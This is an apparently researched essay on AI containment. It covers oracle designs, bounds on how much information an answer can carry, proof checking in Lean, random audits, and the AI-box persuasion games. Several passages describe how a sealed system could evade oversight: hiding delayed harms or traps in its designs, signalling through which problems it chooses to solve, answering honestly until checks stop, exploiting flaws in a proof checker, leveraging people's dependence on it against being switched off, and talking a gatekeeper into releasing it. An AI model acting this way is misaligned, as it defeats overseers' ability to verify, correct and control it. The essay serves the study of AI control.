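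Tomokiyo also said that some of the remaining ciphers could stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help the AI. Some messages are so short that several keys produce a sensible reading, and then a solver can't tell which is right, however clever it is. If the sender used a random key as long as the message, and only once, every message of that length is equally consistent with the coded text. A superintelligence could only guess from what people usually write.

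Yudkowsky accepts this kind of limit. He says that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. If a gatekeeper chooses the code for the server room lock by rolling a die six times, the system's first guess has a one in 46,656 chance of being right, however well it understands physics, dice or the gatekeeper.

### What a webcam can't show

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote a long reply to the falling apple example, conceding that the first few frames would be very informative. From two of them, a superintelligence might work out that the red patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. But once it knows that the apple falls at a constant acceleration, the two-thousandth frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

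The frames also contain very little information about gravity as Newton understood it, a force by which all masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple roughly a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the movement is more than ten times too small, but this hardly matters.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. On video the apples fall side by side, which looks like evidence against any attraction between them.

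To explain the fall by Newton's law, the superintelligence would have to assume an enormous mass somewhere off camera. A simpler explanation would be that the floor pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in 1798, but he had to build a delicate balance and shield it from drafts. This type of experiment, titotal writes, "cannot be conducted by accident". The essay also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics made by software that contains no law of gravitation.

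Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be among the theories under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, while titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would think it fairly likely. Yudkowsky may be right about the weaker claim. But a long list of theories that includes the right one is not much use to anyone who wants to build something, because they need to know which theory is right. In Yudkowsky's own story, excellent minds took the theory of the changing grid seriously for ten years and needed a new picture to refute it.

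A superintelligence that had read a physics textbook wouldn't need to work out the laws of physics from the apple. The dispute matters for facts that people haven't discovered yet, or have discovered but never written down.

### Calculating from known laws

When the relevant laws are already known, a system can do a great deal without observing anything. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and experts in neighboring fields would need much longer. Each problem has a definite answer that can't be guessed.

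GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without internet access, it got 46, using only what it had learned in training and programs it wrote on its own machine. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 either way. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but corrected the marks after the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

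The result without the internet is more relevant because the conditions are close to those of a sealed system. Each model took the test only once, so the gap between 49 and 46 could be chance. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of the literature, so sealing such a system wouldn't cut it off from what physicists already know. It can sometimes do without apparatus too. One problem asks about the patterns that form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, and a simulation can replace a wind tunnel because physicists trust the equations.

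The one problem that no model solved is to find an equation that produces a given curve. It is closer than the other problems to the task in *That Alien Message*, which is to infer a law from data. I put little weight on it, though, because the solution depends partly on wordplay.

The test also starts late in a physicist's work, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, though they had solved famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer inside the box can check a proof.

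Even when the laws are known, exact calculation may be hopeless. A water molecule has ten electrons. Suppose a physicist divides the space around it into a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, so that each electron has 1,000 possible positions. Describing the electrons' quantum state on this grid takes a number for every combination of positions, which is 1,000^10, or 10^30, numbers. Chemists have very good approximations for water, but for larger molecules they often learn how good an approximation is only by comparing it with measurements. A superintelligence might find much better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they can get.

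### Waiting for the laboratory

Proteins can contain thousands of atoms, and a design that looks good often fails in the laboratory. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced laboratory tests of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins, as many medicines do. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), says that 35 of the 322 designs bound, or 10.9 percent, with at least one success for every target. The laboratory had to test all 322 because no one could tell beforehand which ones would bind.

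The model did far better when it started from molecules that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound. Earlier experiments had settled most of the difficult questions about those molecules.

*Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a similar campaign by Anthropic. Claude chose and operated specialized design programs, and two outside laboratories found that 354 of its 1,320 designs (about 27 percent) bound their targets. The two campaigns used different targets and methods, so we can't use the two figures to rank the models.

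An 11 percent success rate would limit a sealed system less if people were willing to test its designs. If each design has an independent 10.9 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.891^20, or about 90 percent, so a gatekeeper with a laboratory would probably soon have a protein that binds. But a plan that needed five new designs all to work the first time would have a chance of 0.109^5, or about one in 65,000. Even at 90 percent per design, all five would work only 59 percent of the time. The vials in Yudkowsky's story start a chain of this kind, in which machines build machines that build more machines, and Yudkowsky assumes that every step works.

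An experiment in OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) shows what a system can do when people carry out its instructions. GPT-5 had to improve a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them. For the joining step, it proposed 8 to 10 variations per round. Scientists tested them, counted the bacterial colonies and sent back the results, but gave little other help. GPT-5 also suggested 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original procedure.

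Most of the improvement came from a simple change to the second step. The scientists spun the bacteria to the bottom of the tube and removed half the liquid before adding the DNA. People usually avoid treating these cells so roughly because they consider them fragile. The cells tolerated it, but the scientists could only be sure of that by trying it. They also needed experiments to rule out false leads, since several variations that had looked best at first did much less well on a second test.

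One round of this experiment took one or two days, which is quick for biology. If a project needs N rounds and each takes t days, it lasts at least N × t days, even if the thinking takes no time. A more intelligent system could lower N by proposing better experiments, but it couldn't make the bacteria grow faster. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard to find and hard to verify. This makes it difficult to say how far N could fall.

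### Forecasts and chaos

Even a mind with its own laboratories would be unable to answer some questions. Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that extra skill improves predictions less the further ahead they reach. A sophisticated weather model forecasts tomorrow much better than a simple one, but for a day months away it can do no better than the average for that time of year. They expect economies and politics to behave similarly, because so many people, each hard to predict, affect one another.

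The reason is that small errors grow. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e that doubles every two days. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, which takes 2 × log₂(E/e) days. Making the starting measurement a thousand times better adds 2 × log₂(1,000) days, or about 20, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster than the large ones, so the gain would be smaller. A sealed system has a further disadvantage, because better measurements require better instruments and it has none.

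Barak and Edelman use this to separate two kinds of AI. Short-term AI produces things that people can judge on their own merits, such as a program or the design for a bridge. Long-term AI makes strategies that play out over years, which nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried them out. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage. They cite the Swedish test scores as part of their support for this.

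Barak and Edelman's argument works only if human leaders are already close to the point where more skill stops helping. They illustrate this with a sketched curve, but have no measurements of where that point lies for business or politics. Weather forecasters have extended their own limit by days with better models and data. A commenter on the essay also objects that showing most long plans fail isn't enough, because an AI needs to find only one that gives it a large advantage.

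Another commenter rightly points out that scientists don't have only short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture in three dimensions, and nobody knew whether it would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. But mathematics isn't chaotic. Without news from outside, a plan to win an election would be out of date within a week, whereas a sealed mind could follow a plan like Hamilton's for a thousand years because a correct step in a proof stays correct.

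### Steering instead of predicting

Barak and Edelman's argument is mainly about prediction, so an obvious reply is that a planner can often manage without predicting much if it can control what happens. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house warm without a weather forecast by measuring the temperature and turning the heating on or off.

Tokamaks, a type of fusion reactor, are a more impressive example. They hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, inside a magnetic field. Nobody can predict every ripple in the plasma far ahead. Instead, sensors track its shape and position, and a computer adjusts the magnets thousands of times a second, before small disturbances grow. Good managers do something similar when they change their plans after a bad month. An AI system with access to a company's accounts and email could do it much faster, and for every department at once.

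This reply is weaker for a sealed system, because control requires current measurements and a way to act on them, and a sealed system gets both only through people. If errors double every two days and the gatekeeper reports once a day, an error grows by about 41 percent between reports, which leaves plenty of time to correct it. If she reports every 20 days, it grows 1,024-fold. With a plasma, the disturbance would wreck the experiment in less time than she needs to read one sentence. A sealed system could write the program that controls the magnets, but people would have to install it, and the system could improve it only if they sent back data.

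Many things that people care about change slowly enough for a gatekeeper to report the changes in time. A drug trial takes years, and a company's strategy rarely changes more than once a month. A system that got weekly news of either could correct its advice. But the gatekeeper would decide what to include, and she might leave out something important because she didn't realize it mattered. She could also send false news to see how the system responded, and the system would have few ways to check whether the news was true.

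But she would have a strong reason to keep the news accurate, because advice based on old or false information soon becomes useless. The scientists in the DNA experiment sent GPT-5 their real colony counts after every round because they wanted better proposals in the next one.

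## Can its answers be used without giving it influence?

People who send a sealed system accurate news do it because they mean to act on its advice. Yudkowsky and Soares think acting on its advice is enough to defeat the purpose of the seal. They argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that a system that can't affect the world is safe but can't cure cancer or improve an engine. If people let it affect the world to get those benefits, they lose the safety, because asking it to invent a new technology already gives it a great deal of influence.

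Suppose an isolated superintelligence may talk only to Alice, who asks it for a better battery and gets a recipe with forty steps. She orders an unusual salt, has a part machined to an odd shape, and heats the mixture at 412 degrees for nine hours. She can confirm that she did each step correctly, but she can't tell why the temperature is 412 degrees. If one step served a purpose other than making the battery, she would carry it out as carefully as the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare inspecting such an invention to inspecting a machine built by advanced aliens who badly want to trick you.

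The argument works well for Alice, but it treats any influence as a total loss of safety. A prison that lets inmates send letters is less secure than one that doesn't, but it still confines them. How much safety people lose depends on how much the system can choose and how much of its output they can check.

### Counting influence in bits

One way to measure a channel is to count the outcomes the system can choose among. Twenty yes-or-no answers let it choose among a little over a million.

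Suppose a chemist has a list of about a million known compounds and wants an antibiotic. She asks the system whether the best candidate is in the first half of the list, then which half of that half, and so on. After twenty answers, one compound is left. If the system has aims of its own and she can't check its answers, it can lead her to any compound it chooses, but only from the list. If she removed every dangerous compound beforehand, the worst it can do is waste her time in the laboratory.

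By contrast, a 3,000-character page of English text carries about 3,000 to 4,500 bits. Each letter carries only about 1 to 1.5 bits, because a reader could have guessed much of it from what came before, but the number of possible pages still has more than 900 digits. More importantly, the chemist didn't write the options. The page could describe a compound that nobody has ever made, suggest a different project, or raise a subject she didn't ask about, such as her assistant's low pay.

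People can also accidentally let a system that only answers yes or no write the whole recipe. The chemist could ask whether the first letter of the best recipe is in the first half of the alphabet, then keep halving the options until she has the letter. Each character takes about five questions, so 15,000 questions give her the whole page, written by the system. Limiting it to yes or no protects her only while people write the options it chooses between.

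In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong considers a system that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Allowing "undetermined" raises the number of possible sequences of twenty answers from about a million to about 3.5 billion. A probability given to three figures has roughly a thousand possible values, so it carries about 10 bits. Armstrong accepts that a richer answer may be worth the risk if it saves follow-up questions. He also suggests resetting the system after every run, which would make it harder for the system to spread a plan over many answers. Resetting matters if there are many users, because a thousand people asking twenty yes-or-no questions a day receive 20,000 bits between them, enough for at least four pages of text.

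The number of bits in an answer measures how much the system can choose, which may have little to do with how much happens as a result. A novel contains several hundred thousand bits and usually has no major consequences. But if an officer asks whether a radar signal is a real missile attack, a one-bit answer could start a nuclear war, because people have already built the missiles and decided what to do after a "yes".

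### Answers that people can check

The system would lose much of its control over the chemist if she could recognize a wrong answer. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding those two numbers, but anyone can check them by multiplying on paper, without having to trust whoever supplied them.

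Mathematicians now have far larger examples. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One of the papers is 199 pages long, and no human referee could check papers by reading them as fast as the model can produce them.

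About 45 percent of the papers came with code for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the ones before. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura, the language's chief architect, points out that people can also export a proof and check it independently, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

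OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, and call this normal for frontier mathematics. A human reader might not be able to tell a deliberate error from mistakes like these, but Lean would reject the proof either way, so the author's motives hardly matter once a proof is checked.

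### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement is the one she wanted. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

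This mistake is fairly safe, because Lean would reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse. If a careless or dishonest author required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would apply to no numbers, and Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof.

Reading the statement can be quick or nearly hopeless. In the 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. By contrast, Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of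 finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the hardest definitions, and thinks the proof's success is the best evidence that the statement is right.

Sometimes the code covers less than the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. For one algebra conjecture, open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that every file covered the main result, and Xena has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. But a gatekeeper who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily overestimate what the computer had confirmed.

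Checking a proof can itself give a superintelligence influence, because somebody has to run its code. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author ran it in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The computer ran out of memory, and the check worked only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through. A superintelligence with a reason to pass off a false theorem would look for such faults. A second checker, written by other people, would make this much harder.

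Even perfect checking wouldn't reveal why some problems got answers and others didn't. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. There is no sign that the model held anything back. But suppose a sealed system could solve all 4,000 and chose to answer 372. There are about 2^1,780 ways to choose them, so the list of solved problems could carry as much information as half a page of text, even if every proof was correct. The system could also solve the problems that lead towards a technology it wanted people to have, and pretend to fail at the rest. The gatekeeper could change the list of problems, but she couldn't easily tell which unsolved problems were too hard and which the system preferred not to solve.

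A correct answer can also do harm. A fast way to factor large numbers would be easy to check, but it would break encryption that many banks and websites rely on.

Most theorems are much further from use than that. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. He expects mathematicians to find some once they understand the new ideas, and gives this as a reason to keep human understanding central. As long as people do the understanding, they also decide what to build. He also mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding and the applications to AI as well. People who did that would be in much the same position as Alice, except that their recipe would start from a correct theorem.

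### Drugs, machines and policies

People have to test a new drug on patients, because no computer can check it the way Lean checks a proof. Trials include a limited number of patients and last a limited time. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, because the chance of seeing no cases at that rate is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent. At that rate, ten million patients would have about 10,000 reactions.

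Doctors accept this risk with ordinary drugs, but the side effects of those drugs are accidental. A superintelligence that knew how the trial worked could try to design a drug whose harm appears only after eight years, or only in combination with another common medicine. Armstrong calls hidden traps of this kind "poison pills" and thinks people might be unable to detect them.

A superintelligence could in principle hide a delayed harm in its answers, but this would be hard without a laboratory. Only about 11 percent of GPT-6.2's new protein designs bound to their targets, and designing a harmful effect delayed by eight years is much harder than designing a protein that binds. A superintelligence would do better, but nobody knows by how much. If it needed experiments to perfect the trap, people would have to run them, and each one would give them a chance to notice something odd. A subtle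 trap is therefore most plausible in fields where a system can calculate the result from known laws.

Computer code is one such field, where even a human can hide a flaw from someone who reads the source code. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson described a rigged compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. It added a secret entrance whenever it translated the login program, and it copied its hidden instructions into any new compiler it translated. An inspector could then read the source code of both programs and find nothing.

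Engineers can usually test whether a machine does its job. It is much harder to test that it does nothing else, which is what Alice would need to know. She could insist on designs made of standard parts she understands, but then she would have to do without any battery that required something new. For software, she could ask for a proof that the program meets a specification. She could check the proof, but it would protect her only against things somebody had thought to rule out in the specification.

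People can't run a proper trial of a policy. If a central bank raises interest rates on a system's advice, the bank never finds out what would have happened otherwise. The system could give slightly biased advice for ten years and have a plausible explanation for every disappointing result. On policy questions, it would therefore have much the same power as a trusted human adviser.

### No general test for harm

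Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it is harmful. Such a procedure would have made all this matter less. Their proof combines a harmless program T with a harmful one that starts only if T stops. A perfect procedure would therefore also have to determine whether T ever stops, which no procedure can do for every program.

For example, T could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so the procedure would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether the combined program was dangerous. With a small change to T, the procedure would have to settle any other conjecture that a single numerical counterexample could refute.

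Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to the containment of a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program and can perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

An individual case may be solvable even when no general method exists. The paper itself uses busy beavers as a comparison. These are simple programs that run as long as possible, or write as many symbols as possible, before stopping, and no general method can identify them. Alfonseca and colleagues report that the record holder among programs with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 rivals were still unresolved. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur researchers settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof that no five-state program runs longer and then stops.

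A gatekeeper who accepts only Lean proofs doesn't need a general method either. She only has to check one finite text against fixed rules, which takes a finite time, rather than predict everything the superintelligence might do. Likewise, people can leave a machine under a dozen meters of concrete without a general test for harm. The theorem doesn't rule out keeping a particular system sealed or checking a particular answer.

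Alfonseca and colleagues would reply that such restrictions make the system useless for the most important problems. Engineers can prove that some programs are safe, such as those used in train scheduling, but only when the programs and their inputs are very restricted. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody could tackle epidemics or poverty within those limits. This is a serious objection, close to Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma, but it rests on a judgment about which tasks can be split into checkable parts, and computability theory doesn't settle that.

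The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that it would be reasonable to be as confident about a superintelligence. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to have harmful aims would probably share that doubt, but it rests on what the superintelligence might want and be able to do, not on the theorem.

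### Why an oracle is safer

Even if no filter can sort every harmful output from every harmless one, people can still restrict what kind of system they use. One of Armstrong's reasons for preferring an oracle to a system that acts freely is that an oracle can be physically confined. A clever system with factories could escape in many ways that a box without machinery rules out. Simple barriers are best, since a system might hack an advanced lock but can't break through a wall.

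Another reason is that people could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give a free-acting AI different values, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. That is a much shorter list than a complete set of human values, though Armstrong doesn't think even that is easy to build into a machine.

Accuracy isn't enough to make an oracle harmless. Suppose people ask for the chance that a bank will fail, and their reaction to the forecast affects the result. If the oracle announces 2 percent, depositors stay calm and the chance is 2 percent. If it announces 95 percent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, so the oracle can choose either one without saying anything false.

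Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate people through their answers, and propose two designs without that motive. One, a low-bandwidth oracle, can send only a limited amount of information. The other, a counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody would read what it wrote. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, a device occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. The designers reward the oracle only for its accuracy on those occasions, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. If asked how likely a bank is to fail, it would give the chance of failure in a world where it had said nothing.

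This works well for warnings. An oracle could predict that a dam will collapse if nobody reads the prediction, and engineers who read it could then repair the dam without hurting the oracle's score. But the design can't supply Alice's battery this way, because nobody would build an invention from an erased page, so there would be no result to score. The design also assumes that the reward determines the system's goals. Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* warns that a powerful system without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

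### Trust and dependence

Armstrong recommends random tests for answers that people could work out themselves, only more slowly. People should choose which answers to test only after the oracle has given them, so that it can't be honest only when it will be tested. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers all turn out to be correct, people can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three in 1,000 are wrong.

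Testing a sample of answers protects well against an oracle that lies often, but poorly against one that lies once, about something important. If one answer in a million is a lie and people test 1,000 of them, they have a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Armstrong also suggests putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. A lie would then succeed only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if their motives differ enough.

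Tests also cost money, and they seem less worthwhile as the system's record improves. Suppose a check costs $1,000 and an undetected error costs $1 million. After n correct answers and no wrong ones, a standard estimate of the chance that the next answer is wrong is 1/(n + 2). Skipping a check then has an expected cost of $1,000,000/(n + 2), which falls below $1,000 after about a thousand correct answers, so a business trying to minimize costs would stop checking. But this estimate assumes that errors are accidental. A system could deliberately answer correctly until the checks stopped, and then mislead the business. The business could guard against this by continuing random audits after they no longer seemed worthwhile, though it might face pressure to cut the expense.

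An honest oracle could also gain influence as people come to depend on it. Suppose a hospital uses one to set drug doses, and for fifteen years it does this better than any doctor. The hospital hires fewer pharmacists, the older doctors retire, and the younger ones never learn to set difficult doses themselves. In the first year, the staff could have switched the oracle off and gone back to their old methods within hours. After fifteen years, some patients would die if they did. Armstrong fears that people could come to depend on an oracle so heavily that they wouldn't dare turn it off, whatever it did, and a system with aims of its own could use that in bargaining. This could happen while the oracle stayed isolated, and checking every dose wouldn't prevent it, because the doses would be right.

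## What did the AI-box experiments show?

An oracle that a hospital can't do without gains influence slowly, by being right for years. Many people have worried that a superintelligence would gain power much faster by talking its gatekeeper into opening the box. Nobody can test this with a superintelligence, but since 2002 people have tested it with a human playing that role.

### The argument before the games

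In December 1998, members of the Extropians list, a mailing list about future technology, argued over whether an AI could be contained, in a thread called *Singularity: AI Morality*. Billy Brown listed reasons to think containment would fail, which he had come up with in fifteen minutes. He argued that nobody had ever written a large program without security flaws, and that an AI could also bribe its keepers or give away a valuable program containing a seed of itself. It could claim in court to be a person held as a slave, or win over the reporters who came to interview it.

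Brian Atkins (1998) replied by imagining a corporation that keeps its AI in a locked room, with no link to other computers and very strict rules for the staff. Brown (1998) then asked what the corporation would use the AI for. The locked room wouldn't protect people if they ran programs they couldn't understand or built machines the AI designed. Brown thought an AI somewhat smarter than humans might be useful in the room, but that anything a superintelligence sent out would be a trap.

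Other people, like the first speaker in Yudkowsky's early dialogue, were sure that talk alone could never make them let an AI out of its box. They planned to keep it there until it convinced them it was friendly. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI. In a July 2002 message to another list, SL4, he explained that he wanted to show these people they were wrong.

### The rules

The two players chat privately by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays her a small sum agreed in advance. The only other fixed rule in the first two games was secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote the remaining rules afterwards, as a guide for later players.

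The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but she can drop out of character, and she can refuse to let the AI out, even for a bad reason or no reason. She wins if she hasn't let the AI out after two hours.

Some rules help the AI player, who decides the result of every test in the role-play. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players treat the cure as real. If she wants a week to think, they treat the week as having already passed. She can't ask her friends for advice or destroy the hardware before the two hours are up.

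For the AI to win, the gatekeeper also has to release it knowingly and willingly. Tricking her into typing the right words doesn't count. It also doesn't count if she accepts the blueprint for a device that builds things atom by atom, or gives the AI a limited internet connection, even if a real AI could obviously escape that way. A gatekeeper could therefore win the game while doing what Alice does with her battery recipe. The games test whether people will open the box, so a refusal doesn't mean the AI had no influence on them.

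### The games on record

Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. People then began to offer thousands of dollars to play. He played three of these games, winning the first and losing the next two, and then stopped because he disliked "the person I turned into when I started to lose".

People other than Yudkowsky have also played the AI. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by habryka, Ruby and Multicore, lists 26 games by Justin Corwin. A player called Tuxedage reported several games in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013). Ron Garret, a critic of Yudkowsky's games, played the AI and lost. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), a gatekeeper called datawitch reported releasing a player called Ra.

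| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Probably thousands | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Probably thousands | Kept in |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Probably thousands | Kept in |
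| Around July 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people | Not reported | Many released, not all |
| Not reported | Ron Garret | Not reported | Not reported | Kept in |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | One person | Not reported | Kept in |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not reported | Kept in |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Not reported | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Two people | Not reported | Both kept in |
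| By December 2013 | Tuxedage | Two people | Not reported | Both released |
| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | None | Released |

Accounts of the experiments differ. According to a footnote on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky bet nothing against the gatekeeper's $20, and the gatekeeper paid. But under the 2002 rules, Yudkowsky would have paid if he lost. The footnote also omits Yudkowsky's two defeats, which makes the results look much stronger than they do in the full record.

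habryka and colleagues give no total for Corwin, saying only that "many - but not all" of the 26 gatekeepers released him. A commenter on Tuxedage's post, who seems to have been thinking of these games, recalled that everyone but one woman gave in, but admitted to an "extremely fallible memory". Tuxedage's title is a little misleading because Tuxedage got one of the two wins as the gatekeeper. The later tally of three wins and three losses fits the games Tuxedage played as the AI.

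### What the numbers can bear

A single release refutes the claim that nobody would ever release the AI. Russell and McFadzean were both confident that they wouldn't, but two hours of typing with another human changed their minds. If a human in the AI's role had a one in 1,000 chance of winning each game, the probability of winning exactly three out of five would be about one in 100 million, so anyone who held that estimate should either give it up or doubt the reports.

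Five games are too few to estimate precisely how often gatekeepers give in. They released the AI in three of the five, or 60 percent, but an exact 95 percent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent. If the true rate were 15 percent, three or more releases in five games would happen less than 3 percent of the time, and if it were 95 percent, three or fewer would be about as unlikely.

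Adding Tuxedage's six games brings the total to six releases in eleven games, with a confidence interval for the release rate of about 23 to 83 percent. But this calculation combines the results of two AI players as if they were one, and it doesn't account for a change in the rules. Tuxedage's rules make it harder for gatekeepers to hold out, because they ban checking Facebook during the game and typing "k" after every message without reading it.

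The sample probably also contains too many wins for the AI, since players have less reason to write about a game in which the gatekeeper simply refused for two hours. Tuxedage thought that people had played a great many games, that AI victories were "definitely the exception", and that a gatekeeper should win by default. If so, the AI's win rate across all games could be far below 60 percent.

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on the rules page and didn't claim to have measured a success rate. In another message to the list, he distinguished the experiment from ordinary role-play, where both sides should have a fair chance of winning. In the experiment, finding that the AI player had no chance at all would have been a good answer to the question.

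### Secret transcripts

Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason, given in July 2002, was that people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for the argument, and would go on believing that nothing could work on them. This is a fair point, because a different gatekeeper might have faced a different argument, and people who can resist one argument can't conclude that they would resist another.

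Garret objected that keeping experimental data secret is "anathema to science", and that without the data nobody could rule out a conspiracy between the two players. Players of the science fiction game Eclipse Phase had a similar argument in Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*. One contributor, a scientist, doubted that the games had happened at all. Another knew some of the people involved and found them sincere, but agreed that somebody ought to run the experiment properly and publish it.

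A hoax seems unlikely. Anyone faking the results would have had little reason to fake two defeats. Wallace, who beat Yudkowsky, said there were no cheap tricks and both had kept to the spirit of the rules. In Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic, a third person read the logs and confirmed the players had followed the rules. At least one pair, MileyCyrus and Dorikka, published their log.

The bigger problem with secrecy is that it limits what anyone can learn from a genuine release. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether the AI player found an argument that would work on a trained guard or the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that exists only in a game. For example, a gatekeeper who already worried about AI might not have minded a result that made other people worry too. Byzantine Laser also pointed out that a list of the methods would help people design defenses. Another contributor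 replied that the list would contain only methods that humans can think of, so relying on it would be a bit like chimpanzees building a trap for humans that no chimpanzee could escape.

### Small stakes and willing players

A gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in 2002 only missed out on ten or twenty dollars. One who released a real superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, so she would presumably try harder to resist. Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes but only one of the three with larger stakes. Shulman, the gatekeeper who lost a game with larger stakes, had tried to ignore the money because he was curious about Yudkowsky's method. He concluded that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a serious reason to win, and he still favors keeping AI systems boxed where it makes sense.

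Five games are too few to establish that Shulman is right, though he may be. If money made no difference and three of the five gatekeepers were going to give in anyway, there would be a 30 percent chance that both gatekeepers in the low-stakes games were among those three.

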